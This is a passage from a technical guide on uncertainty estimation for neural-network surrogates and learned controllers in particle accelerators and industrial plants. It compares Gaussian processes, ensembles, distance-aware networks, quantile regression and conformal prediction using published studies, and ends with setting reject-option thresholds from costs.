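The outputs for the 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles bound a 90% interval, which can extend further on one side of the prediction than on the other. One network can produce all the quantiles in a single pass, so the method takes little compute.

The interval describes the scatter in the training data, which is aleatoric uncertainty. Far from the data, its two limits are extrapolations like any other network output, so the interval may be wide or narrow regardless of the actual error.

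### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process bases each prediction on how similar the new input is to every training record. For two inputs a distance d apart, a common measure of similarity is

c = s² × exp(−d² / 2ℓ²),

where s is how much the plant's response varies overall and ℓ is the distance over which engineers expect it to change. With n records, the prediction and its variance are

ŷ = cᵀ(C + vI)⁻¹y and σ² = s² − cᵀ(C + vI)⁻¹c.

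Here c is the list of similarities between the new input and each record, C is the n-by-n table of similarities among the records, y is the list of measured values, v is the noise variance and I is the identity matrix. The term subtracted from s² is the amount by which nearby records reduce the uncertainty, and it falls to zero when the new input is far from every record.

With a single noise-free record, the uncertainty is s × √(1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²)). If s is 1 mm and ℓ is 2 amperes, the uncertainty is zero at the record, 0.47 mm one ampere away, 0.80 mm two amperes away and 1.00 mm six amperes away. This built-in growth with distance is the method's main advantage for safety, but the growth depends on ℓ. If the engineers had set ℓ to 20 amperes, the uncertainty six amperes away would be only 0.29 mm. The uncertainty also never exceeds s, even when the prediction error does.

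The exact method needs much more memory and computation as the archive grows. For n records, the table has n² entries, so a thousand records need 8 megabytes, and the 175,000 records that trained the first Fermilab Booster surrogate would need 245 gigabytes. Solving the equations takes a number of steps proportional to n³, so doubling the number of records multiplies the computation by eight. Gaussian processes therefore suit Bayesian optimisation, where a session produces at most a few hundred records, and several methods for safe tuning rely on them.

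### Distance-aware networks

A distance-aware network is an ordinary neural network with an approximate Gaussian process as its output layer. The last hidden layer turns the input x into a list of numbers h(x), and the output layer turns those into D features:

Φ(x) = √(2/D) × cos(W·h(x) + b).

The software draws W and b at random once and keeps them fixed. The dot product of two inputs' features approximates their similarity, so the calculation needs a table of only D² entries (65,536 for D = 256 features), however large the archive. Each prediction takes one pass.

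The layer compares hidden values rather than inputs, which creates a problem. Ordinary training can give two very different inputs almost the same hidden values if they produce the same output. An unfamiliar input could then land among familiar ones. To prevent this, Schram and colleagues added a penalty during training for violating

L₁ × ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ≤ L₂ × ‖x₁ − x₂‖,

where ‖…‖ is a distance. They set L₁ to 0.75 and L₂ to 1.25, so two inputs 10 units apart should have hidden values between 7.5 and 12.5 units apart. Since the penalty applies only to inputs in the training data, it makes large distortions elsewhere less likely but does not rule them out.

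### Calibration error

Calibration error is the average gap between stated and observed uncertainty. To compute it, engineers construct intervals at several levels for a set of test cases and count how many intervals contain the measured value. Suppose the results are:

| Stated level | Intervals that contain the measured value | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 38% | 0.12 |
| 80% | 66% | 0.14 |
| 90% | 80% | 0.10 |

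The calibration error is (0.12 + 0.14 + 0.10) / 3 = 0.12. When the levels are spaced evenly from 0 to 100%, intervals that contain the true value half as often as stated have an error of 0.25, and intervals that never contain it have an error of 0.5.

For yes-or-no predictions, the software groups cases by stated probability and compares each group's average probability with its share of correct predictions. The error is the average gap between the two, weighted by group size. If 600 predictions average 98% and 98% are correct, while another 400 average 80% and 74% are correct, the error is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.06 = 0.024.

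Calibration error can be low overall even when a model's intervals are too wide in one regime and too narrow in another. If 90% intervals contain the true value in every case in one regime and in 80% of cases in another equally common one, they contain it in 90% of cases overall. Engineers should therefore compute calibration error for each regime, as they do with prediction error.

If intervals are consistently too narrow, engineers can multiply them all by a constant chosen using held-out data. The ensembles in *Automated simulation-based design via multi-fidelity active learning and optimisation* (2025), a study of laser fusion, needed a factor of about 3.5. But no single factor suits every regime. In *Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction* (2026), for example, a fusion surrogate's 90% intervals contained 89% of test cases from a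 familiar machine but 81% where it had to extrapolate. Conformal prediction, a more formal way of widening intervals, guarantees their coverage, but only for data like the calibration data. *Conformal Uncertainty Quantification of a Normalizing Flow Surrogate* (2026) points out that a reinforcement-learning controller will not produce such data.

### Early tests at SLAC

Researchers at SLAC, the Californian laboratory that runs a free-electron laser called the Linac Coherent Light Source (LCLS), tested several of these methods early. *Bayesian Neural Networks For Uncertainty Estimation In Particle Accelerator Applications* (Mishra, Edelen and colleagues, 2020) compared ensembles with Bayesian neural networks. A Bayesian network learns a range for each of its internal weights instead of a single value, and draws new weights from those ranges for every pass.

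Ensembles and Bayesian networks were both tested on measurements and simulations of SPEAR3, an electron storage ring, and on simulations of the LCLS accelerator. Their intervals were apparently meant to contain the true value in about 90% of test cases. The ensembles' intervals did so in 46% to 52% of cases, and the Bayesian networks' in 87% to 91%. Measurement noise can't fully explain the ensembles' shortfall, since two of the three datasets came from simulations.

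Mishra and colleagues also reported how wide each method's intervals had to be to contain 90% of cases. On SPEAR3, the ensembles needed intervals about twice as wide as the Bayesian networks. On the LCLS data, the ensembles needed slightly narrower intervals than the Bayesian networks (0.28 against 0.32) and had half the average prediction error. The ensemble's main fault on LCLS was therefore the scale of its intervals, which a constant factor could have corrected.

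*Uncertainty Quantification for Virtual Diagnostic of Particle Accelerators* (Convery, Smith and colleagues, 2021) describes networks trained to predict how the current varies along an electron bunch, since measuring this profile destroys the bunch. The networks predict it from a spectrum that instruments can record without disturbing the beam. The study used 4,046 measured LCLS pulses. The researchers scored each method of estimating uncertainty by the share of the measured profile inside its interval, and gave more weight to the parts with high current.

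An ensemble of 16 networks scored 0.71 with intervals of two standard deviations, which should contain about 95% of cases if errors follow a bell curve. Quantile regression scored 0.97 with 90% intervals. Much of the difference is probably because the ensemble's spread did not include measurement noise, which quantile regression learns directly. Monte Carlo dropout made the predictions worse and gave inaccurate limits.

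Convery and colleagues also tested the methods on a pulse from a different operating mode. Both the ensemble and the quantile intervals widened sharply, and the ensemble intervals contained most of the measured profile. They concluded that the methods could identify out-of-distribution pulses, but one pulse is very little evidence for that. Their random split of the data had also put similar pulses in the training and test sets.

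### The Fermilab Booster comparison

The 2022 study by Schram and colleagues tested surrogates more thoroughly under unfamiliar conditions. Its three surrogates of the Booster's magnet power supply were nearly identical, except that one used Monte Carlo dropout, one quantile regression and one a distance-aware output layer. Each took the last 15 time steps and predicted the next one. The training data left out the regime in which the Main Injector's current is near its maximum. The team tested the surrogates first on familiar data and then on the full test set, which included the missing regime.

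| | Dropout | Quantile regression | Distance-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Familiar data** | | | |
| R² | 0.835 | 0.864 | 0.853 |
| Typical error (scaled units) | 0.032 | 0.029 | 0.030 |
| Calibration error | 0.020 | 0.015 | 0.014 |
| **Including the missing regime** | | | |
| R² | 0.694 | 0.836 | 0.784 |
| Typical error (scaled units) | 0.104 | 0.076 | 0.088 |
| Calibration error | 0.252 | 0.275 | 0.091 |

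All three methods were well calibrated on familiar data, which gave little reason to prefer one. When the data included the regime missing from training, all three underestimated their error, and calibration error rose about 13-fold for dropout, 18-fold for quantile regression and more than 6-fold for the distance-aware network.

In the second test, quantile regression gave the most accurate predictions but the worst uncertainty estimates. Accuracy depends on how well the network extrapolates, while its interval still reflected the scatter in the training data. Its typical error grew by a factor of 2.6, but its R² barely fell because the signal varied much more in the regime missing from the training data.

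The full test set still contained familiar cases, so calibration in the missing regime alone was probably worse for all three methods than the second set of figures shows. The ranking is also based on one missing regime at one accelerator.

The team then raised one input step by step until it left the range of the training data. The distance-aware network's uncertainty rose the most, while quantile regression's stayed very small. No measurements existed for these artificial inputs, so the team could not check whether the larger uncertainty was large enough.

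Rajput, Schram and Somayaji (2023), in *Uncertainty Aware Deep Learning for Particle Accelerators*, reported that a similar distance-aware surrogate gave uncertainties at least twice as high in the regime missing from its training data as elsewhere. They also trained a distance-aware network on one type of fault to predict errant beam at the Spallation Neutron Source. It detected over 40% of errant pulses of that type and of a second type absent from the training data, with false alarms on fewer than 0.5% of normal pulses. Its uncertainty was higher on average for the second type. They warned that the number of features in the output layer could limit how well such a network captures uncertainty. If a large training archive already uses nearly all of these features, an unfamiliar input may partly resemble the training data.

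Schram and colleagues left out ensembles because of the computation they require, so the comparison does not show that distance-aware networks are better than ensembles. For the Booster, an ensemble would have needed only modest computing time. Training one distance-aware surrogate took two to three hours on one graphics processor, so training five networks of that size would take about half a day.

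### Two comparisons from 2026

Work on the LHC has made distance-aware networks easier to train. In *Flexible Spectral-Normalized Neural Gaussian Process for Dynamic Aperture Prediction* (2026), El-Bachir, Van der Veken and colleagues used 1.07 million simulated particles. Their networks predict from a particle's starting point and the machine settings whether it will stay in the ring for the full simulation. The method sets the variances automatically during training, so engineers don't need a computationally demanding search for good values.

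They compared it with Monte Carlo dropout and with deep deterministic uncertainty, which fits a Gaussian to the hidden values of each class and treats inputs as uncertain when their hidden values fall in low-density regions. An ensemble would have required too much computation.

| | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96.1% | 0.020 |
| Deep deterministic uncertainty | 97.0% | 0.016 |
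| New distance-aware method | 96.8% | 0.019 |

The team trained each network only once, so chance could explain these small differences. They also mapped the uncertainty for three machine configurations. The new method's uncertainty was highest near the edge of the stable region, where errors are likely. Deep deterministic uncertainty gave less sensible maps, and in two configurations its uncertainty was higher inside the stable region than outside it. Three examples are weak evidence, but they show that two methods with similar calibration errors can assign high uncertainty to different predictions.

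The LHC networks were not tested on out-of-distribution data. Their calibration errors are close to those of the Booster surrogates on familiar data, which is little evidence of how they would perform in a new regime. El-Bachir and colleagues estimate the total uncertainty without separating it into aleatoric and epistemic parts, because recent research casts doubt on whether methods can do so reliably.

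In *Comparison of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ebert, Catalan Aragall and colleagues (2026) trained a surrogate for fluid flow simulations on the swirling wake behind a cylinder, then tested it on three increasingly unfamiliar datasets: a calmer part of the same flow, a steady flow between two plates, and random noise.

Evidential learning was tested alongside ensembles, dropout and Gaussian processes. An evidential network outputs its prediction, an estimate of the noise variance and a number ν, which acts like a count of supporting observations. Its epistemic variance is the noise variance divided by ν, so a noise variance of 0.04 and a ν of 4 give an epistemic variance of 0.01. This takes only one pass through the network, but ν is a learned output and isn't guaranteed to be small for an unfamiliar input.

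The surrogate uses one network to compress the flow into a short list of numbers and a second to predict how the list changes over time. The scores below give the chance that a random unfamiliar case has a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The first score is for the compression network alone and the second is for the full surrogate.

| Method | Same flow, new region | Flow between plates | Random noise |
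|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of six | 0.95, 0.54 | 1.00, 0.57 | 1.00, 0.72 |
| Gaussian process | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Evidential learning | 0.62, 0.99 | 0.72, 0.96 | 0.78, 1.00 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.61, not tested | 0.55, not tested | 0.65, not tested |

The ensemble went from excellent to barely better than guessing. Ebert and colleagues attribute this to training all the second-stage networks with the same compression network and then pairing them with different ones. Training each pair together would probably have prevented much of the drop. This mistake is easy to make when a surrogate has several parts, and testing the compression networks alone did not reveal it.

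The Gaussian process's perfect scores are probably optimistic. The team chose its settings, including ℓ, partly by how well they separated the unfamiliar datasets from the familiar one. Engineers building a surrogate for a plant can't do this for conditions they failed to anticipate, because they have no data from them. The Gaussian process also gave the flow between plates a higher uncertainty than random noise, although that flow is simple and fairly predictable, and this kind of error would cause false alarms in a control room.

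Dropout did poorly, probably because the team used a rate of only 0.1% to protect accuracy. Evidential learning detected unfamiliar inputs well in the full surrogate but had the largest prediction errors of the five methods. The fifth method, a Laplace approximation, estimates uncertainty from how sharply the training error rises as the weights change. It scored below 0.05 on the flow between plates, meaning it nearly always assigned lower uncertainty to that flow than to familiar data.

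These scores measure only how well a method ranks cases. A method that assigns an uncertainty of 0.01 mm to familiar inputs and 0.02 mm to unfamiliar ones gets a perfect score even if the prediction errors on the unfamiliar ones are 1 mm.

### What uncertainty estimates cannot detect

All of these methods calculate uncertainty from the current input and what the model learned in training, so a change in the plant does not affect the uncertainty unless the input also changes or the model is retrained. Suppose, after a repair, the corrector magnet in the earlier example moves the beam by 0.4 mm per ampere instead of 0.5. At 3 amperes, the ensemble still predicts 1.50 ± 0.01 mm, but the beam moves only 1.20 mm. A Gaussian process or a distance-aware network would fail in the same way, because 3 amperes is as close to the training data as before.

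A biased sensor can have the same effect. Suppose a thermometer reads 20 °C when a magnet's cooling water is at 26 °C, and the archive covers 10 to 22 °C. The reading is within the archive's range, so the model gives a low uncertainty even though the true temperature is outside it. The methods can flag a bias only if it produces an unusual reading or combination of readings. *Wasserstein-type Gaussian Process Regressions for Input Measurement Uncertainty* (2026) adapts Gaussian processes to inputs with random errors, and tests them on magnet settings in a linear accelerator. This helps with scatter around the true setting, but not with a constant offset.

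Ensembles also miss any mistake that all their members share, as with the saturating magnet. The mistake may come from the source of the training data. For example, the members of an ensemble trained on the Proton Synchrotron simulations described earlier would probably have agreed on the wrong beam profile.

Engineers can detect such faults by comparing predictions with what the plant does next. After the magnet repair, a single reading would differ from the prediction by 0.3 mm, far more than the stated uncertainty. If the faulty sensor measures the result, engineers need a second, independent sensor.

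### Choosing a method

For datasets of up to a few thousand records, a Gaussian process is usually the best first choice, because its uncertainty grows with distance from the data and its assumptions are easy to inspect. Engineers should set the length scale ℓ from plant data, then leave a whole operating regime out of the training data and check that the uncertainty grows enough to match the errors there.

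For a larger archive, an ensemble of at least five networks is a sensible default if there is enough computing power. Engineers should train the networks on different runs and from different starting values, add an estimate of the noise, and test the whole surrogate rather than one part. When training takes as much computation as it did for the LHC, a distance-aware network is a good alternative. Quantile regression is useful for describing noise, but a controller that may leave the range of the training data also needs a separate check of how far it is from that data.

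Fermilab's chip ran its small policy network so quickly that it could easily run five networks of that size within the Booster's time limit. Monte Carlo dropout with 128 passes could take too long for a larger network. An exact Gaussian process slows down as records accumulate, so engineers should measure its response time with the largest dataset it will use.

If a bad prediction only wastes a few minutes of beam time, one method with intervals checked on held-out runs may be enough. If it could damage equipment or cut off a town's supply, engineers should use two methods that fail in different ways and treat a prediction as suspect when either gives a high uncertainty. In the corrector example, the ensemble missed the saturated magnet, but a Gaussian process with ℓ set to 2 amperes would have flagged 10 amperes as far from any record. Neither method would detect the repaired magnet, so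 the controller's limits and the machine protection system should not depend on the stated uncertainty being right.

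## Error bars with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction measures a trained surrogate's errors on held-out cases and uses them to set the width of its prediction intervals. If new cases resemble the held-out ones, the intervals contain the true value at least as often as specified, however poor the surrogate is. Ensembles and quantile regression offer no such guarantee. A learned controller makes it hard to keep new cases similar to the held-out ones, because its actions change the cases the surrogate has to predict.

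### From past errors to an interval

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used version, split conformal prediction. Engineers set aside a calibration set, which consists of cases with known outcomes that played no part in training. For each case they compute a score, a number that is larger when the prediction is worse. The simplest score is the absolute error |y − ŷ|, where ŷ is the prediction and y the true value. They sort the n scores from smallest to largest and, for a target coverage of 1 − α, take as the threshold q the score in position

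k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

The interval for each new prediction is ŷ ± q.

Suppose a surrogate predicts beam position, and the engineers have 500 calibration cases and want 90% coverage. Then (n + 1)(1 − α) is 501 × 0.9 = 450.9, so the threshold is the 451st smallest score. If that score is 0.3 mm, a prediction of 1.2 mm gets an interval from 0.9 to 1.5 mm.

The guarantee follows from counting ranks. Together with the new case, there are 501 errors, which can be ranked from smallest to largest. If the new case is of the same kind as the others, its error is equally likely to have any of the 501 ranks. The interval contains the true value when the new error is among the 451 smallest, which has a probability of 451/501 = 90.02%. With the 450th score as the threshold, the probability would be 89.8%, just short of the target. The argument doesn't depend on how the surrogate works or how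 its errors are distributed, though a worse surrogate gets wider intervals.

The positions are equally likely only if the 501 cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of their results is equally likely. Independent cases from the same conditions are exchangeable, but exchangeability is a weaker requirement than independence (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*). Readings from a drifting machine are not exchangeable, because the newest error tends to be among the largest.

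The 90% is also an average over the calibration sets that the engineers might have drawn. With any one set of 500 cases, the true coverage is usually between about 87% and 93%. With 1,000 cases, it is typically between 88% and 92%, according to Angelopoulos and Bates.

Higher coverage requires more calibration cases, because the position k cannot exceed n. A 90% interval needs at least 9 cases, a 99.9% interval 999, and an interval that misses once in a million 999,999. With fewer cases, the only interval with the guarantee is infinitely wide. Conformal intervals therefore cannot directly provide the failure rates that a safety function needs. At the Fermilab Booster's 15 cycles a second, even perfectly calibrated 90% intervals would miss three times every two seconds on average.

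### The FACET-II study

*Conformal Uncertainty Quantification of a Normalizing Flow Surrogate*, a November 2026 study from Stanford and SLAC, applies the method to FACET-II, an electron accelerator for plasma experiments. A drive bunch of electrons makes a wave in a plasma, and a witness bunch behind it gains energy from the wave. The experiments need a high peak current, so the machine compresses the bunches strongly.

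The surrogate predicts the particles in both bunches from 37 machine parameters, 12 in the injector and 25 in the linear accelerator. It is a normalizing flow, a network that learns a reversible transformation between random points from a normal distribution and the particles in the beam. The researchers trained it on about 11,000 simulations and ran 1,000 new ones for calibration, with settings drawn at random from the training range. In 45 of the new simulations, the machine lost most or all of the witness bunch, leaving 955 to calibrate that bunch's intervals.

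For fixed-width intervals, they calibrated on half of the new simulations and tested on the other half, repeating this for 500 random splits. They measured errors in emittance and peak current on a logarithmic scale, so those intervals are expressed as factors. A factor of 2 means that the simulated value should lie between half and twice the prediction.

Adaptive intervals change width with the machine settings. The researchers trained a small model to predict the 5th and 95th percentiles of the surrogate's error, which gives a lower limit a and an upper limit b for the true value. The score is then

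max(a − y, y − b),

which is positive if y falls outside the limits and negative if it falls inside. The final interval runs from a − q to b + q. This took half of the simulations for training the small model, a quarter for calibration and a quarter for testing.

| Property | Fixed interval | Median adaptive interval |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between bunches | ±7.0 µm | ±6.6 µm |
| Drive bunch emittance (x) | Factor of 1.37 | Factor of 1.36 |
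| Drive bunch slice peak current | Factor of 4.95 | Factor of 2.34 |
| Witness bunch slice peak current | Factor of 2.88 | Factor of 2.00 |
| Drive bunch dispersion (x) | ±37.0 mm | ±24.0 mm |
| Witness bunch dispersion (x) | ±45.9 mm | ±39.0 mm |

Each type of interval contained the simulated value in 89.5% to 90.9% of test cases, but some were much wider, and so less useful, than others. The slice peak current, for example, is the highest current in any of 40 slices along the bunch. For the drive bunch, the upper limit on this current is about 25 times the lower limit with a factor of 4.95, but only about 5.5 times with the median adaptive factor of 2.34.

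The fixed interval is wide because the surrogate typically predicts only 43% of the simulated slice peak. Strong compression creates sharp spikes in the current, and the surrogate smooths them out. The surrogate's predictions are within 2% of the simulated value where compression is weakest, but only 30% to 41% of it where compression is strongest. Adaptive intervals can be narrow where compression is weak and wide where it is strong. Calibration revealed that the surrogate underpredicts these peaks but did not correct its predictions.

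The team also built a region for the whole beam in six-dimensional phase space, where each particle has three position and three momentum coordinates. They ran the simulated particles backwards through the flow. If the surrogate were perfect, the particles would then form a round cloud with 95% of them within a radius of 3.55. Each beam's score is the radius that holds 95% of its particles, and the thresholds were 4.45 for the drive bunch and 4.67 for the witness bunch. Running a ball of the threshold radius forwards through the flow gives a region shaped like the predicted beam. This region held at least 95% of the electrons in about 90% of test beams. Its median volume, relative to a simple ellipsoid with the same guarantee, was 0.19 for the drive bunch and 0.49 for the witness bunch.

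### Local failures behind a good average

In the most compressed fifth of the FACET-II cases, the fixed 90% intervals contained the drive bunch's dispersion (how far a particle's position depends on its energy) in only 62% of cases for x and 73% for y. Overall coverage was about 90%, so for x it must have averaged

(0.90 − 0.2 × 0.62) / 0.8 = 97%

in the other four-fifths. Adaptive intervals raised the two figures to 80% and 82%, still well short of the target. The experiments depend on strong compression, so the intervals are least reliable in the conditions that operators most want.

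The same thing happens with plant data. *Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing* (Gao, Perathoner and colleagues, 2026) used data from about 1,200 production batches from a chemical process at Merck. Its intervals met the 90% target on average but fell below it for batches near the plant's quality limits, where the surrogate was also least accurate. As a result, the intervals gave warning of only about 80% of the batches that went outside the limits, when an operator might have expected 90%.

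Angelopoulos and Bates explain that no method can promise 90% coverage at every individual input without further assumptions. Engineers who check coverage separately for each regime should use the lowest figure if the controller will run in the regime where it occurs.

### Leakage from the training data

The FACET-II team ran 1,000 new simulations for calibration. It also tried calibrating on the validation set left over from training, where 62% of the simulations had the same injector settings as a training simulation. The resulting intervals covered only 80% to 91% of new settings, depending on the quantity.

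The surrogate had already been trained on those injector settings, so its errors on them were smaller than they would be on new settings. Suppose errors are spread evenly between 0 and 1 mm for new settings, and between 0 and 0.5 mm for settings shared with the training data. If 62% of the calibration set has shared settings, the threshold is 0.74 mm instead of the 0.90 mm needed to cover 90% of new settings, so the intervals cover only 74% of them. Adding calibration cases with the same mixture of settings would not correct the shortfall.

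Engineers should therefore keep calibration data as strictly separate from training data as they keep test data. They should also avoid calibrating on any data they used to choose between surrogates, because they may have chosen the surrogate partly for its fit to those particular cases.

### Why the guarantee lapses in control

A calibration set drawn from an archive reflects past operators' choices. In the earlier example of weak and strong focusing, the surrogate's errors were about 0.1 mm in familiar conditions and 5 mm in a rare one that the new controller produced 20% of the time. Intervals calibrated on the archive would be a few tenths of a millimetre wide and would almost never contain the true value in the rare condition. If they contained it 90% of the time elsewhere, coverage under the new controller would be about 0.8 × 90% = 72%.

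Optimisation can reduce coverage far more. In the earlier example, 100 settings are equally good and the surrogate has a typical error of 1%. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, an interval of ±1.64% has a 90% chance of containing the true performance of a setting picked at random. But an optimiser picks the setting with the largest overestimate, so the interval contains that setting's true performance only if none of the 100 overestimates exceeds 1.64%. The chance of this is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%.

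*Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) calls this situation feedback covariate shift. The model is trained on past data and then used to choose the next inputs, so the new cases depend on the old ones and no longer come from the same distribution. The coverage guarantee then lapses, even if the plant responds to each setting exactly as before.

The coverage guarantee also fails when the calibration cases come from a simulator that differs from the machine. The FACET-II intervals cover what the simulator would produce. For the Proton Synchrotron surrogate, which matched its simulations but not the machine, conformal intervals calibrated on simulations would have been narrow and wrong. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) describes the same failure in a system calibrated on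 synthetic images and then used on real ones. The intervals keep a plausible size, so users get no sign that they are wrong.

### Weighted, group-wise and online methods

Statisticians have developed several ways to restore the guarantee, and each replaces exchangeability with a different assumption.

Weighted conformal prediction gives more influence to calibration cases that resemble the new conditions. The weight of a case with input x is

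w(x) = (probability of x in service) / (probability of x in the calibration data).

Suppose 450 of 500 calibration cases are at low beam current and 50 are at high current, and the new controller will spend half its time at each. Low-current cases get a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and high-current cases a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. The threshold is the score at which the running total of the weights, added from the lowest score up, reaches 90% of the full total, which includes the new case's own weight. Because the weights are uneven, the 500 cases are only about as informative as 180 equally weighted ones.

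The method assumes that the plant responds to a given input as it did before, that the calibration data includes every condition the controller will produce, and that engineers know the weights or can estimate them very accurately. The last assumption is hard to satisfy when there are dozens of settings. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) attributes the limited practical use of such methods to this difficulty. Fannjiang and colleagues extend the weights to inputs that a trained model has chosen, but their method still requires the probability of each choice and a plant whose response hasn't changed.

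*A trust layer for fast pedestal-stability surrogates* (Vakhshouri, 2026) tests weighting on a surrogate that predicts how fast an instability grows at the edge of a fusion plasma. When the surrogate was calibrated on one range of plasma shapes and tested on another that did not overlap with it, weighting gave infinite intervals in 99.7% of cases. Those intervals are correct, since the calibration data contained nothing comparable, but a controller can use them only as a signal to fall back on something else.

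Group-wise methods, also known as Mondrian conformal prediction, compute a separate threshold for each operating regime. The guarantee then holds within each regime if its cases are exchangeable and numerous enough, and if engineers can identify the regime before seeing the outcome. In Vakhshouri's test, a single threshold covered only 78.4% of strongly unstable plasmas. Separate thresholds for different ranges of the predicted growth rate raised coverage to 88.4%. A new controller can still break exchangeability by using the harder settings within a regime more often, as *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) notes.

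Adaptive online methods correct the intervals as results come in. In the version that Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced, the software changes the permitted miss rate αₜ after every prediction:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − mₜ),

where mₜ is 1 if the last interval missed and 0 if it did not, and γ is a step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which widens the next interval, and a success raises it by 0.0005. Nine successes balance one miss, so the long-run miss rate settles at 10%.

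This method needs no assumptions about the data, but the true outcome has to become known after each prediction, and the guarantee holds only over the long run. Starting from αₜ = 0.1, the miss rate over T predictions is within 181/T of the target. After 1,000 predictions it could still be 18 percentage points too high, and after 10,000 it is within 1.8 points. The Booster would reach 10,000 predictions in 11 minutes, while an hourly grid forecast would take almost 14 months. The method also widens the intervals only after a miss, which is acceptable for buying reserve power but not where the first miss could send a beam into the wall.

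### A test on two British wind farms

In *The Cost of Coverage*, Somers (2026) compared these approaches on operating data from two wind farms, Kelmarsh in England (12.3 MW) and Penmanshiel in Scotland (28.7 MW). Six forecasting models predicted output 30 minutes, 3 hours and 24 hours ahead, each with its own 90% interval. To imitate real operation, Somers retrained the models every 30 days, delayed the weather forecasts by six hours and used each error for calibration only once the outcome would have been known. Calibration used up to the latest 1,000 scores.

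Ordinary conformal calibration, which pooled all wind conditions, brought overall coverage close to 90% at both farms. For day-ahead forecasts by quantile regression, for example, coverage rose from 83% to 90% at Kelmarsh and from 78% to 90% at Penmanshiel. In high winds, coverage was often much worse. Somers then calibrated separately for forecast wind speeds below 5 metres per second, from 5 to 11, and above 11. The table gives day-ahead coverage in the highest group, with Kelmarsh first and Penmanshiel second.

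| Forecasting model | Own interval | Pooled calibration | Group-wise calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA, a standard time-series model | 45%, 65% | 53%, 65% | 88%, 88% |
| Ensemble | 73%, 63% | 87%, 79% | 89%, 91% |
| Quantile regression | 81%, 77% | 89%, 86% | 88%, 90% |
| TabPFN, a large pretrained model | 89%, 92% | 89%, 90% | 88%, 90% |

During high winds, group-wise calibration cut the energy that fell outside the intervals by more than 40% compared with pooled calibration. The amount dropped from 0.23 to 0.13 megawatt-hours per forecast at Kelmarsh and from 0.50 to 0.29 at Penmanshiel. The intervals were also 2% to 4% narrower on average. Group-wise calibration did not help TabPFN, because its own intervals were already reliable.

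Online adaptation helped mainly with short forecasts. With the best adaptive rule picked in hindsight, Somers improved a combined score for interval width and misses by 3.5% at 30 minutes but still made it 1.0% worse at 24 hours, when each correction arrives a day late. One rule with a large step size kept coverage at 90% for quantile regression at Kelmarsh, but its day-ahead intervals were 73% wider than those from pooled calibration.

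The group-wise method relies on the weather forecast to choose the right group's threshold. In 16% of the periods with high winds, the forecast had predicted average winds, so the software used the wrong threshold. Coverage in those periods was about 55%, no better than with pooled calibration or no calibration. Somers excluded periods when the farms were under orders to reduce output, which are most common in high winds, so the test leaves out some of the conditions a grid operator would face.

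*Enhanced Renewable Energy Forecasting using Context-Aware Conformal Prediction* (Moradi, Tanneau and colleagues, 2025) tested weighting on day-ahead solar forecasts for three large US grids. The method gives more weight to past hours with similar conditions, which avoids estimating probabilities but assumes that similar conditions produce similar errors. In Texas, coverage rose from 77.5% to 90.1% for total solar output and from 47.9% to 90.1% for individual sites.

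### Recalibrating on new cases

The most direct remedy is to recalibrate on fresh cases from the new conditions, and a few dozen may be enough. When Vakhshouri trained and calibrated the fusion surrogate on less triangular plasmas and tested it on more triangular ones, coverage fell from 90.1% to 85.3%. Calibrating on 30 simulations of the new shapes restored it to 90.3% on average. However, coverage was 82% or lower in the worst 5% of random draws of 30 simulations, about what the theory predicts for a set that small. With only 10 simulations, the intervals were twice as wide.

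Engineers have to choose the calibration cases at random. Cases chosen because the surrogate is most uncertain about them are not exchangeable with ordinary ones, so they cannot calibrate its intervals, although measuring them may be the best way to improve the surrogate.

Real measurements can also correct intervals calibrated on simulated data. In *Diagnosing and narrowing the simulation-to-real gap in powder X-ray diffraction* (2026), intervals calibrated on synthetic data covered too few real measurements. Recalibrating on real measurements restored the target coverage, although part of the improvement came from filtering the cases. One recalibration isn't enough when a plant keeps changing. Gao and colleagues found that coverage fell after a raw-material supplier moved production, and that it approached 90% again only when they updated the model every five batches, or roughly every ten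 days.

Engineers should calibrate an accelerator controller on cases that the controller itself produces on the machine, at a beam current low enough for misses to be harmless. At 10 seconds a step, as at PSI, 500 cases take 83 minutes. But consecutive steps are nearly alike, so engineers should spread the cases over several days and check coverage again as they raise the current. The threshold applies only to that controller. If engineers retrain it, they need new cases or an extra margin. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) proposes such a margin, based on a known limit to how much the change in policy can increase the errors.

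## Rejecting unreliable predictions and choosing a fallback

An uncertainty estimate protects a plant only if a high value changes what the controller does. A learned controller with a reject option acts on a prediction only if the prediction's uncertainty score is below a threshold. Otherwise, it asks an operator or switches to a fallback, such as a conventional controller. Engineers have to choose both the threshold and the fallback, and a bad fallback can do more harm than the prediction it replaces.

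### Setting the threshold from costs

Let p be the chance that acting on a prediction is a mistake, W the cost of a mistake and F the cost of the fallback. Acting costs pW on average and falling back costs F, so the controller should reject the prediction when

p > F / W.

If a wrong action loses an hour of beam time (W) and the fallback loses a minute (F), the threshold for switching to the fallback is a 1 in 60 chance, or 1.7%, that the action is wrong. If the fallback itself fails with probability q, and a failure loses as much beam time as a wrong action, the threshold rises to q + F/W. A fallback that fails once in 100 uses would raise it to 2.7%.

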